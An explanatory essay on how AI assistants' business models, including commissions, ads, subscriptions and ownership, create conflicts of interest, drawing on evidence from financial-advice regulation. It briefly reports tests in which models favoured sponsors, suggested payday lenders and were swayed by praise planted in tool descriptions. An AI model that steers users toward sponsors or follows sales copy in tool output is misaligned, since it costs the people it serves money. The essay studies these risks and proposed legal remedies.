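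| How the provider earns its money | Extra income if the traveller takes the $260 flight | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% from the dearer airline only | $26 | The original one |
| 10% from every airline | $12 | Dearer goods still pay more |
| A flat $15 from every airline | None | A sale still pays more than no sale |
| Commissions passed back to the user in full | None | Sellers can pay in other ways |
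| 20% of the user's saving on a "usual" $300 fare | $24 less | The provider gains by inflating the usual fare |
| $5 for each search | None | More searches than the user needs, done in a hurry |
| A monthly subscription | None | Keeping the user from leaving |
| Ads kept apart from answers | None | Answers that leave the user with a reason to click |
| No seller payments at all | None | The provider may favour its own products |

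### Treating every seller alike

If both airlines pay a 10 per cent commission, the provider still earns more from the more expensive flight, $26 on a $260 fare compared with $14 on a $140 fare. It now recommends the cheaper flight if it values a dollar of the traveller's money at more than 10 cents of its own, compared with 22 cents when only the more expensive airline paid. That is better, but the bias grows with the price gap. At 5 per cent, a $2,000 laptop earns the provider $75 more than a $500 one.

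A flat fee per sale closes this gap but creates smaller ones. The provider earns two fees from two one-way tickets but only one from a return, and it earns nothing if the agent advises the user to stay at home. The flat fee also works only if every seller agrees to pay it. If one airline refuses, the provider must either drop it, which hides its fares from the user, or list it for free, which brings back the original gap.

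The provider could instead collect the $26 and credit it to the traveller. The $260 flight then costs $234, still $94 more than the other one, and the provider has no reason to prefer either. If it keeps half the commission, it earns $13 more from the $260 flight. A provider that keeps none of it needs another source of income, and sellers can still influence it with payments under other names, such as research fees.

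### Charging the user

A share of the savings is the only design in the table that pays the provider more for the cheaper flight. Against a usual fare of $300, the $140 flight saves $160, and the provider takes $32. But the provider will normally decide what the usual fare is. If it picks $400, its fee for the same flight rises to $52, and the traveller's total cost goes from $172 to $192. The fee also ignores quality, so the agent may choose a flight at five in the morning with two stops. This design probably works best where an old bill sets the baseline, as with household electricity.

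A subscription pays the same whichever flight the traveller takes, but a provider that charges users can still charge sellers too. A company that collects $10 a month from the traveller and $26 from the airline has the same commission gap as before, though it has more to lose if the traveller notices and leaves. Refusing sellers' money removes the gap, and subscription income can help the provider afford to do that.

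Even when an agent is funded by subscriptions, its provider wants subscribers to stay whether or not they need the service, and it pays for the computing time each search uses. Its most profitable customer pays every month and never asks for anything. When a customer does ask for a flight, the provider saves money by checking three airlines instead of thirty.

Human advisers have also found recurring fees attractive. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, surveyed more than 4,100 advice firms in 2025 and found that around 90 per cent of clients were on ongoing advice. Firms reported reviewing about 30 per cent of their files on new advice but only about 20 per cent of those on ongoing advice. Some clients need regular help, especially after they start drawing a pension. But in research for the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), consumers who wanted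 support with a complicated decision generally wanted it only once.

### Getting paid when the answer is no

When a provider charges a fee per task, its agent's loyalty depends heavily on whether the provider still gets paid for advising against a purchase. British pension advice is a good test. A defined benefit pension guarantees an income for life, and its owner can sometimes permanently exchange that guarantee for a pot of money to invest. The law requires the owner to take advice first if the benefits are worth more than £30,000. Many advisers used to charge only if the client went ahead with the exchange.

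According to Financial Reporter's *New DB transfer data shows 'dramatic impact' of adviser charging structures*, 68 per cent of clients transferred when the adviser charged only if they did, compared with 28 per cent when the fee did not depend on the outcome. The adviser's incentive may not explain all of that difference, because people who had already decided to transfer had little reason to avoid an adviser who charged only for transfers.

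In October 2020 the FCA banned these contingent fees, with a few exceptions, and required advisers to charge the same whatever they recommended. Financial Planning Today reports that the number of people receiving full advice fell from 58,956 in 2019–20 to 9,239 in 2023–24, and the number of transfers from 32,452 to 3,981. Transfers therefore fell from 55 per cent of advised cases to 43 per cent. Most of the fall in transfers came from fewer people getting advice, and lower transfer values were partly responsible.

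*Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* (Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson, 2025) estimates that the ban reduced the number of firms giving pension transfer advice by about 195 within two years, but describes this result as inconclusive. The FCA had expected clients who transferred to pay £2,500 to £3,500 less. Instead, the average fee for clients advised to transfer went from about £6,900 just before the ban to £7,100 two years later. Clients advised not to transfer had often paid nothing before the ban, but now had to pay. Bridger and colleagues did not measure whether the advice improved, because they thought doing so would cost too much.

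An assistant that charges only for completed bookings has the same incentive these advisers had. One that charges for the search gets paid even if it tells its user not to travel, but the user may resent paying for that advice.

### What followed the British ban on commissions

The UK imposed the "no seller payments" design on a whole industry. At the end of 2012 it banned investment advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommended, and in April 2014 it extended the ban to online fund platforms.

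The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that sales shifted sharply around the date of the commission ban, from products that had paid high commissions to those that had paid little or nothing. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commission, but advisers' own charges rose for at least some clients, so the reviewers could not say whether investing had become cheaper overall. The reform also required advisers to get better qualifications, which makes it harder to credit the ban with any improvement in their advice.

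The evidence on fund platforms is better, because researchers can see exactly what the platforms recommended. These websites are also more like AI assistants, because they recommend a few products to people who can't examine thousands. *Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data from 2006 to 2015 on three of the largest British platforms, each of which published a list of "best buy" funds. Before the ban, funds typically paid a platform between 0.5 and 0.75 per cent of the customer's investment each year, and customers could not see how much.

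Funds that paid a platform more got on its recommended list more often. Paying an extra 0.42 percentage points raised a fund's long-run chance of a place from 4.2 to 6.4 per cent. Platforms favoured their own funds even more, giving them a 14.6 per cent chance compared with 3.9 per cent for otherwise identical funds. To check whether the favoured funds were better in ways the data did not capture, Cookson and colleagues looked at the ratings of Morningstar, a research company without the same conflicts, and found no such tilt. Customers were wary when a platform recommended its own fund, but not when it recommended one that paid it well, since they had no way of knowing about the payment.

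After the ban, costs to investors fell by 0.26 percentage points on funds that the platforms sold both before and after it. Including funds that the platforms dropped or added, costs fell by 0.33 points, or £33 a year on £10,000. The lists also became more useful, and for the first time they contained information that Morningstar's ratings did not.

But the platforms' preference for their own funds grew, as one would expect when a company loses one way of profiting from its recommendations and keeps another. An AI company that refuses commissions but runs its own shop would have much the same temptation to favor its own products.

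### The Dutch ban and the argument about returns

The Netherlands introduced its ban on commission in 2013 and extended it to investments a year later. Unlike the British ban, it covers mortgages. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, considers it a success. In *Speech bij AFM Board member Hanzo van Beusekom*, van Beusekom told an audience at the European Parliament that Dutch investors pay average ongoing costs of 0.57 per cent a year on equity funds, compared with 1.47 per cent across the EU. Exchange-traded funds, which usually follow a market index, became much more popular once advisers no longer lost commission by recommending them.

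The cost figures somewhat overstate how much the ban saves investors. Van Beusekom also puts the average European commission at 0.7 per cent a year, so most of the 0.9-point difference may be the commission itself. A Dutch investor who pays an adviser directly still pays for the advice, but on a separate bill.

Oxera's *Improving consumer engagement with financial services*, which draws on a report for German insurers, also points out that the Dutch had tightened several other rules at about the same time. The Dutch finance minister accepted that nobody could separate their effects from the ban's. Index funds also grew in countries without a ban. New issues of structured products, complicated investments that banks once sold widely to the public, fell from 170 in 2010 to 25 in 2021, but Structured Retail Products notes that the steepest drop came before the ban. The ban may still have contributed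 to that drop, because the sellers knew it was coming.

Two studies from 2023 reached different conclusions about whether commission bans made investors richer. Sebastian, Noth and Grafe (2023) found that household wealth earned 1.5 to 2 per cent more a year in OECD countries with bans than in those without. *Effects of Bans on Inducements Revisited* (2023), by the German fund industry's trade association, BVI, estimated that the British and Dutch bans raised returns by 0.04 per cent a quarter, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

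Neither result is conclusive. Sebastian and colleagues' difference is more than twice the average commission, so removing commissions is unlikely to explain all of it. BVI's estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 per cent a quarter, so it is compatible with a gain of 4 per cent a year or a loss of nearly as much, and can't rule out the result it appears to contradict. The evidence that bans change which products people buy is much stronger than the evidence that they change how much money people end up with.

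### Who goes without advice?

The main argument against a ban is that people with little money will lose their adviser. BVI estimates that households in the UK and the Netherlands put €84 less per person into funds each quarter because of the bans. The estimate covers only two countries, one of which was going through Brexit, so the drop could easily have another cause.

Kramer (2018), in *The impact of the commission ban on financial advice seeking*, ran a cleaner test. He asked 1,174 Dutch householders to imagine taking out a mortgage with or without an adviser. Half saw the cost of advice as a fee, for example €2,150 with an adviser and €600 without. The others saw it the old way, hidden in the interest rate, for example 2.60 per cent instead of 2.51. On a €200,000 loan, the difference is €180 in the first year. Kramer chose the rates so the two versions would cost roughly the same over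 a typical ten-year term.

| | Chose an adviser, cost hidden in the rate | Chose an adviser, cost shown as a fee |
|---|---|---|
| New mortgage | 67% | 55% |
| Refinancing | 66% | 45% |

People who saw a fee also responded to its size, while those who saw only interest rates hardly did. The drop was largest among people who knew most about finance, some of whom may well have managed alone. But a considerable share of those who went without an adviser knew little. Kramer adds that the price of real mortgage advice fell after the ban, from upwards of €3,000 to about €2,200. People still wanted less of it because they could now see what it cost.

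In the UK, the 2014 review found little evidence that the supply of advice had shrunk, though some people saw the true cost and decided it wasn't worth paying. The wealthy remain the main customers. About 9 per cent of adults take financial advice, and the typical client in the FCA's survey has £250,000 in assets and pays £2,000 a year in fees. That fee is 0.8 per cent of the client's assets, slightly more than van Beusekom's average commission. The FCA's 2020 evaluation found that 54 per cent of adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal support in the past year, and that advice firms faced little pressure to offer them anything cheaper. cep's *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets* concludes that advice seems to have become harder to get, especially for the less well-off. It is unclear how much of this the ban caused, since advisers presumably preferred rich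 clients before 2012 too.

Van Beusekom replies that "no advice is better than bad advice", but that depends on how bad the advice is. In an illustration from the 2020 evaluation, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. Deducting 0.7 per cent a year from the investment for commission still leaves about £20,400. Shares did well that decade, and an adviser who sells an unsuitable product can do far more damage than such a commission. But a saver who would otherwise have left everything in the bank could have done well with a mildly biased adviser. Similarly, the funds on the British platforms' lists beat comparable funds by 0.6 per cent a year over the whole period, even with commissions.

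The UK is now trying something in between. Since April 2026, firms have been able to offer "targeted support", suggestions for groups of people in similar circumstances, without giving full individual advice. The FCA expects it to reach at least 18 million people over a decade, according to *Millions of people set to get extra help with investments and pensions*. Morningstar's *The FCA Is Overhauling UK Pensions Advice, But Will Savers Benefit?* lists platforms, brokers and insurers among the firms that may provide it. Because these firms have products to sell, the support widens access partly by again letting firms with a sales interest guide customers.

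### Leaving the commission and adding a duty

A government can also leave commissions in place but deter agents from acting on them. This raises the right-hand side of the simple condition and leaves the gap unchanged. American regulators tried this with annuities, retirement products that insurers sell through brokers.

Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them, were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard, a legal duty to put the client's interests first. After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 per cent. Brokers changed what they sold in response to a rule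 that never took full effect, as a court struck it down in 2018.

A fiduciary duty might work by improving advisers or by driving some of them out of the market. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, built a model to separate the two effects. Compliance has a fixed cost that is the same however good a firm's advice is, and it may push the firm out of business. The duty also makes low-quality advice more expensive to give, which pushes firms to improve. They found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice and never backfired.

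A ban on commissions does less well in Boehm, another study of annuities. Some retirees then have to choose without advice, and annuities become more expensive because the people who still buy them tend to be those who expect to live longest. These two effects roughly cancel the gain from removing biased advice. For a complicated product that people buy once, a duty looks like the better remedy if someone enforces it.

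### Home buyers' agents after 2024

For decades, American home buyers' agents earned nearly equal percentage commissions, which the seller paid. In eastern Massachusetts, as described earlier, homes whose sellers offered a lower rate were 5 per cent less likely to sell. Uniform rates removed most of the difference in what agents could earn from different sellers at the same price, but agents still earned more on expensive homes. At 2.5 per cent, an agent earns $10,000 on a $400,000 house and $11,000 on a $440,000 one. The extra $1,000 is a weak incentive to make a client spend $40,000 more. Agents have a much stronger incentive to get the client to buy this month instead of waiting, because they earn nothing if the client doesn't buy.

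In 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main trade body for American estate agents, settled a group of lawsuits over these commissions. Since that August, sellers may no longer advertise a buyer's agent's commission in the shared listing databases. Before touring a home with an agent, buyers must sign an agreement that states the agent's pay. The agent may not accept more than that from anyone, so a seller can still pay the agent but can't win the agent over by offering extra.

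A year after the change, the average buyer's agent still earned a commission of about 2.4 per cent, roughly the same as before. That disappointed people who had hoped moving house would get cheaper, but it is weak evidence about loyalty, since an agent can charge a lot and still serve the buyer faithfully. A better measure would be whether homes still take longer to sell when the seller offers the buyer's agent less.

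### What would an assistant without ads cost?

ChatGPT's ads bring in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, so removing them would cost OpenAI an average of about $1 a year per weekly user. Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $96 a year and still has ads.

Ad revenue varies widely from user to user, because advertisers pay much more to reach people with money to spend. If a tenth of users bring in half the revenue, each of them brings in $5 a year and each of the others about 56 cents. The people most willing to pay to avoid ads are probably in that tenth, so an ad-free plan has to charge well above the average ad revenue per user to break even.

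The figure is also likely to rise. ChatGPT had carried ads for less than seven months when it reached the $1 billion rate, and OpenAI has only begun to charge advertisers by results. Someone who asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy reveals at least as much as someone who types "laptop" into a search box. Google's search advertising brought in over $146 billion in 2021, or about $36 per user if four billion people used its search engine. At $36 a user, ChatGPT's advertising would bring in $36 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI now earns in total.

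### The case for letting sellers pay

Three dollars a month is little to a neurosurgeon but a lot to someone on a low income, and a subscription that also covered the computing would cost more. If every loyal agent charged its users, the people least able to afford a bad purchase would have a poor agent or none. Kramer's experiment suggests that many people would refuse to pay even a fair price once they saw it. When sellers pay, a student and a billionaire can use the same assistant, which is an achievement of the advertising-funded web. MediaPost's *How Will 'Your' AI Agents Make Money?* (2025) calls that model "purely parasitic", but concedes that hundreds of millions of people still use Facebook knowing how it works.

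Sellers recover commissions through their prices, so poorer users still pay part of them, as do people who never use the agent. Steering also matters most for poorer users. A $120 overpayment could be a week's food to them, and in the experiments described earlier, several models suggested payday lenders to people who were short of rent.

This is a good argument for labelled advertisements but a weak one for commissions. An ad below the answer can pay for a poor user's assistant without making it profitable to recommend the wrong flight. A commission creates that incentive because the money comes from the recommendation itself. Advertising currently brings in only $1 per user, so OpenAI's subscribers, business customers and investors must be paying nearly all of the cost of keeping ChatGPT free.

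### Do paid plans stay free of ads?

Streaming television suggests that subscribers who pay to avoid ads continue to avoid them, but at a rising price. Netflix introduced a plan with ads in the United States in November 2022 at $6.99 a month, when its cheapest ad-free plan cost $9.99. The following summer it stopped offering the $9.99 plan to new customers, which left $15.49 as their lowest ad-free price. The extra cost of avoiding ads rose from $3 to $8.50 a month for new customers, although nobody paying for an ad-free plan had started to see ads.

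Amazon went further in January 2024, when it put ads into Prime Video for American customers who already paid for it and charged another $2.99 a month to remove them. Ads were the default, and as with Eyeo's exceptions and Google's search deals, the company could count on most people not to change it.

Advertisers want to reach paying customers because they have shown that they can pay. A provider that shows its subscribers no ads gives up that revenue, and the amount grows as its advertising business improves. Earning $1 a year from ads is hardly worth annoying a subscriber, but $36 is more than a third of what Go charges. A provider that already shows ads to its free users can extend them to subscribers by changing a setting, while one that has never sold ads would first have to find advertisers and hire people to deal with them.

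## Does it matter who owns the agent?

A provider's income determines how much it could gain by steering its users, but its owners decide how much weight to give the money users lose as a result. Shareholders, the trustees of a charity and the users themselves would probably weigh that loss differently.

The effect of ownership on what agents do is hard to test, because owners who care more about users also tend to choose different sources of income. Apple and Mozilla come closest to a fair comparison. Apple is owned by shareholders and Mozilla by a non-profit foundation, but both take a share of Google's search revenue and both made Google the default search engine, so ownership made no visible difference to that decision.

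### Why customers own some firms

Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners as the people who have the right to control it and to keep its profits. They are nearly always people who already deal with the firm, as investors, workers, suppliers or customers. A firm has little reason to exploit the group that owns it. But every group is also costly to have as an owner, because someone must supervise the managers and settle disagreements. The most efficient owner is the group j with the lowest total of

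> C_j + Σ_i K_ij

C_j is the cost of ownership by group j, and K_ij is the cost of contracting with group i when group j is the owner.

Suppose an agent's users lose 10 a year to steering when investors own it, and investor ownership costs another 2. If the users owned it, the steering would stop, but holding elections and borrowing the capital would cost 15. Investor ownership is cheaper overall, at 12 compared with 15, even though the users still lose 10.

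When companies began selling fertiliser and hybrid seed in the early twentieth century, farmers, much like an AI assistant's users, couldn't judge the quality of what they were getting. Investor-owned sellers took advantage, so farmers set up their own supply cooperatives. Investor-owned companies regained the market only when buyers could verify quality, which federal disclosure rules helped them do. If agents are similar, ownership matters most while steering is hard to detect.

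Some customers can't judge what they get and are too scattered to run a firm. Hansmann's example is people who pay a charity to feed famine victims on another continent, and an assistant's users fit the description quite well too. The usual solution is a nonprofit, which has no owners because the people who control it may not pay themselves its profits. They gain less by cheating but also have less reason to work hard, so Hansmann thinks pride and professionalism have to motivate them instead. However, a nonprofit may still earn commissions, as long as it spends them on salaries or its cause.

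### Companies that someone can buy

The investor-owned company behind Ghostery, a browser extension that shows and blocks trackers, sold services to the advertising industry. Users could choose to send it data on the trackers they met, and it sold information based on that data to companies that included advertisers. This was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove capture, since the users had opted in and the income did not depend on letting any particular tracker through. In 2017 Cliqz, a German company, bought the extension and ended the data sales, which removed that conflict. But Cliqz's main owner was Burda, a publisher that sells advertising, so the purchase introduced a new one.

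PayPal agreed in 2019 to buy Honey, a free extension that tries discount codes at checkout, for about $4 billion. Honey had about 17 million monthly users, so PayPal paid roughly $235 for each. Honey already earned commissions from retailers, so the sale did not create its conflict of interest. It was later accused of withholding better codes at retailers' request. The sale also gave PayPal users who had already installed the extension and let it read their shopping pages. They did not have to agree to anything for PayPal to take it over.

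The same thing could happen to a provider that had refused commissions for ten years. Its founders might never steer users themselves, but they could sell the company to a buyer who intends to, at a price that reflects the commissions the buyer expects to collect.

### Charters and vetoes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under Delaware law, which governs both, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a traveller who overpaid for a flight can't.

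Both companies also say their mission is to benefit humanity as a whole, which is a much broader aim than loyalty to the user. A board could sincerely decide that commissions serve that aim by paying for research or free access. OpenAI already presents its advertising income as a way to expand access to AI.

Both companies have put some control outside the shareholders' hands. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the operating company's board. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a trust whose members hold no financial stake would eventually elect a majority of its directors, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A stock-market listing can bring in shareholders who never cared about the original purpose. OpenAI's arrangement has not yet been tested in this way, because the company called off its listing in September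 2026 over safety concerns, as Bilanz's *KI-Sicherheits-Krise eskaliert* (2026) reported.

A charter would protect users more directly if it banned payments from any seller the agent ranks. The ban would survive a sale only if an independent body could veto changes to it and if it also bound anyone who bought the software and user accounts without buying the company. Investors would pay less for a company with such a charter, which is one of Hansmann's costs of ownership.

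In 2018 Christian Kroll and Tim Schumacher, the owners of the German search engine Ecosia, gave up their right to sell the company or take profits from it, and a foundation received a veto. Schumacher also backed Eyeo. The arrangement protects Ecosia from a buyer, but it doesn't protect it from its advertisers, because the company still earns its money from search ads.

### Two product testers

An agent that recommends dishwashers needs to know which ones are good. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, and Stiftung Warentest, a foundation that the German parliament set up in 1964, have tested products for decades without selling advertising space. Stiftung Warentest buys products anonymously in shops and sends them to outside laboratories. The figures below come from Consumer Reports' *Financials* and Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023*.

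| | Consumer Reports, year to May 2025 | Stiftung Warentest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $244.4 million | €64.5 million |
| Subscriptions, publications and other sales | 85% | 78% |
| Donations | 13% | None shown |
| Government grant | None shown | 0.8% |
| Fees for using its ratings in advertising | None shown | 8.9% |
| Investment income | $32 million, not in the total | 10.7% |
| Affiliate commissions | Yes, amount not shown | None shown |

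Consumer Reports' *Commercial Service Partners* says that the organization may earn a commission when someone shops through its links to retailers such as Amazon and Walmart. It also collects a fee from TrueCar, a car-buying service, when a member buys from one of TrueCar's dealers. Consumer Reports says that retailers cannot pay for placement or ratings, and that all the fees support its non-profit mission.

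These payments give Consumer Reports a conflict of interest, but the documents show no sign that it has changed a rating because of them. It has 4.59 million members and would be foolish to risk their trust for a few commissions, but readers could better judge the conflict if its accounts showed how much it earns from those commissions.

Almost all of Stiftung Warentest's website income came from subscriptions and single article purchases, so little of it could have come from affiliate links. Its conflict of interest comes from the fees that companies pay to advertise their test results. Taylor Wessing (2020) explains that rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice require companies to get a licence before using the foundation's well-known label. The fee used to be €500, but W&V's *Warentest Siegel wird härter und teurer* reported a rise to €7,000 for print or online campaigns and €15,000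 for television or cinema, with each licence lasting two years. In 2023 these licences brought in €5.7 million, nearly twelve times the government's grant.

A separate body, RAL, has handled the licences since 2013. Under RAL's *Allgemeine Vertragsbedingungen* (2020), a licence depends on a result that the foundation has already published, so a company can't get a better grade by buying one. But few companies will pay to advertise a bad grade, and a more generous tester would sell more licences. Industry also has six of the 18 seats on the foundation's advisory council, which can veto planned projects.

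The foundation's €180 million endowment is probably better protection than the annual grant, because no seller or minister can withdraw the endowment over an unwelcome test. The grant halved between 2022 and 2023. Investment income turned an operating loss of €3.1 million into a surplus of €3.7 million.

An AI assistant would need a far larger endowment. Suppose it cost $20 per user a year and served 10 million people. At the foundation's 2023 return of about 3.8 per cent, covering the annual cost of $200 million would take more than $5 billion. A smaller public project could test products and publish results for other agents to use. Consumer Reports is trying something on that scale, and its *Loyal Agents* describes plans to develop measures of loyalty and build prototype agents that consumers authorise to act for them.

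### If the users owned it

Users who owned their assistant through a consumer cooperative would have no reason to steer themselves, but they might find it hard to govern. Hansmann finds that cooperatives work best when their members want nearly the same thing. Farm marketing cooperatives, for example, typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risk. An assistant's users want different things, and each may lose only a few dollars a year to steering, which is too little to make attending members' meetings worthwhile.

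Members of a cooperative could also vote for commissions. Suppose a cooperative with 100 members could cut everyone's annual fee by $10 if it accepted payments from sellers. Sixty members check prices and would lose $5 each to steering, while 40 trust the agent and would lose $40 each. The proposal passes 60 to 40. Together, members save $1,000 in fees but lose $1,900 on their purchases.

A cooperative that bought only household electricity would avoid much of this, because most members want the same power for less money. Hansmann notes that consumer cooperatives already distribute electricity to many communities in the American West.

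### The blocker that takes no money

uBlock Origin, the free ad blocker that Raymond Hill develops, collects no data and accepts no donations "or any other form of financing". It has no exceptions to sell and no staff whose jobs depend on selling them.

Hill refuses donations for uBlock Origin. On the project's wiki, he argues that they would begin a "slow descent toward becoming dependent on outside funding" and expose the project to other agendas, though he accepts that some projects take donations and stay honest. Hill (2015), in *Why don't you accept donations?*, adds that he wants to be free to move on if he gets tired of the work.

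He used that freedom two months later, when he handed the original project, uBlock, to another developer, who began asking for donations. Hill kept developing his own version, uBlock Origin. In 2018 AdBlock's maker acquired uBlock, which joined Acceptable Ads the following year. The two blockers started from the same code, but only the one that took money adopted Eyeo's exceptions. One pair of projects can't prove Hill's theory, but this comparison is about as close to an experiment as is available on this subject.

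The drawback of independence is that uBlock Origin depends on people who have no obligation to its users. Volunteers maintain the filter lists, which Hill calls "everything", and GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts the project. If Hill stops, nobody is contractually obliged to replace him. The open-source licence allows someone else to continue from his code, but users would have to find the new version and decide whether to trust its developer.

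An ad blocker can survive like this because it runs on its users' computers, so another million users cost Hill almost nothing. An AI assistant needs computing power for every answer.

### The case for agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates", which users control and which have no competing obligations to a platform. An advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They think an advocate that a small company builds on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic would be too fragile, because the model's owner might change its strategy. They therefore propose public funding for computing power and independent open models, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting advocates out.

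Cost is a serious objection. Companies that already run platforms can spread the expense of training and computing over a huge customer base and recover it from sellers. They also have more data, engineers and security staff, so their agents are likely to be better and more convenient. Hundreds of millions of people use platform companies' chatbots even though alternatives exist. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed.

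They reply that agents have an advantage over those earlier projects. A new social network is useless until a person's friends join, but an agent can work across existing services from the first day. This answers the objection about scale well, provided the services give the agent access. It is a weaker answer to the objections about cost and quality, which is why the proposal relies so heavily on public money.

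They also concede that the companies building advocates will have the same profit motive and may later change direction. The histories of Honey and uBlock suggest that this risk is serious. An advocate that is independent of today's platforms could still become a platform itself, so it would need income that doesn't depend on what users buy and a charter that its next owner can't easily undo.

### Running the model at home

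Users can avoid having a provider by running an open-weight model themselves. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers produced by its training. A user who runs the model at home writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and keeps the conversation records. No provider can add a sentence about sponsoring airlines to the prompt or collect a commission on the ticket, and a marketplace that wants concessions in return for access has no provider to bargain with.

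The weights must fit in the computer's memory. At four bits each, a common form of compression, 9 billion weights take up about 4.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold, but a trillion take up about 500 gigabytes, which is too much for one. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that running effective advocates on personal devices would probably remain infeasible for some time. Renting a server from a company that charges only for computing is a reasonable compromise, since that company earns the same whichever flight the traveller takes.

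A small model may be easier for sellers to fool. In Wang's tests, praise in tool descriptions misled the smaller of two OpenAI models more often than the larger one. Someone who switches from a large commercial assistant to a small model at home may avoid the influence of the provider's commissions but become more vulnerable to other companies' sales copy.

A user who runs an open model at home also inherits the choices of the company that trained it. Alibaba, which publishes some of the leading open models, also runs shopping sites. There is no evidence that its models favour those sites, but a user could not rule it out by inspecting billions of model weights. Models also differ in how readily they serve a sponsor, and of the ten open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested, one of Alibaba's served the sponsor most often. No provider would be there to tell a home-run model to favour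 a sponsor, but a tool's reply could contain a similar request.

A model on the traveller's own laptop still depends on other companies' search tools. If one of those tools leaves out the cheaper flight to Denver, the model will recommend the more expensive one, even if the model itself is unbiased.

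## What would a legal duty of loyalty require?

Unlike a charter, which binds one company, a law could bind every provider. Much of the law needed already exists for people who act on someone else's behalf. In 2004 a group of investors bought a hotel in Monte Carlo for €211.5 million. Cedar Capital, the firm that negotiated for them, had also arranged for the seller to pay it €10 million. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the €10 million belonged to the investors, who did not have to prove that they had paid too much for the hotel.

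Cedar was a fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another person's interests first. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries too. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to act under a conflict of interest or to profit from their position, unless the person they serve gives informed consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client, which breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing.

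If the same rule applied to the assistant that books the flight to Denver, its provider would have to hand over a hidden $26 commission even if the $260 flight was the better choice. The rule is stricter than the test for capture, which is met only if the payment changed the recommendation. That helps the traveller, who would need to prove only that the provider took the money secretly, not what the assistant would have recommended without it.

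### Why the duty falls on the provider

An AI assistant can't owe anyone a duty, because the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. It also has no money to pay a court judgment. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want the duty to fall on both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users.

Courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own. Under the common law of agency, the person being served must control what the agent does, and a traveller who types a request does not control the provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that legislators or regulators would have to impose the duty.

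### From data to decisions

The idea began with privacy, when the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. The proposal would have required platforms to keep personal data secure and not use it against the people it came from (Goodman 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Congress never adopted it.

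Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues extended the idea to advice in *AI Loyalty* (2020), arguing that developers should design AI systems from the start to put users' interests first, and to minimise and disclose conflicts of interest. Noam Kolt, who also co-wrote the proposal for agent advocates, then examined how far the law of human agents could apply to software. In *Governing AI Agents*, he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. According to Goodman, Kolt concludes that loyalty would need specific mechanisms in both the agents' design and the rules that govern them.

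The best-known critics of information fiduciaries are David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they pointed out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when users spend longer viewing ads. A duty to users would achieve little unless it was strong enough to conflict with that business. They also worried that the proposal would distract from structural remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies.

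Balkin replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that health and finance companies already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override what they owe shareholders.

These replies address the legal conflict but not the financial one. A company that earns more by steering its users will still want to do so, and its lawyers will look for the narrowest reading of the duty. But American brokers sold fewer high-expense annuities when a fiduciary rule approached, even though their employers also had shareholders. The objection is also weaker for an agent than for a social network, because a booking agent can charge its user, while Facebook would struggle to survive without targeted advertising.

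### Two American proposals

The Stanford brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues sets out four obligations. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which addresses some of the same issues.

| The Stanford brief | Warner's discussion draft |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees | No specific duty to disclose them |
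| Don't steer users to the provider's own or partners' products in ways that materially undermine their interests | No conduct that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user" |
| Use data only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to more | The same limit, but users cannot consent to more |
| Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions | No general rule, but the FTC may set special terms for sensitive settings |

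The brief's proposed duty applies only when an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, so an assistant that recommends a flight but leaves the booking to the traveller might fall outside it. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want to start with health and finance, where regulators already enforce similar duties, so agents that book travel would not be covered at first.

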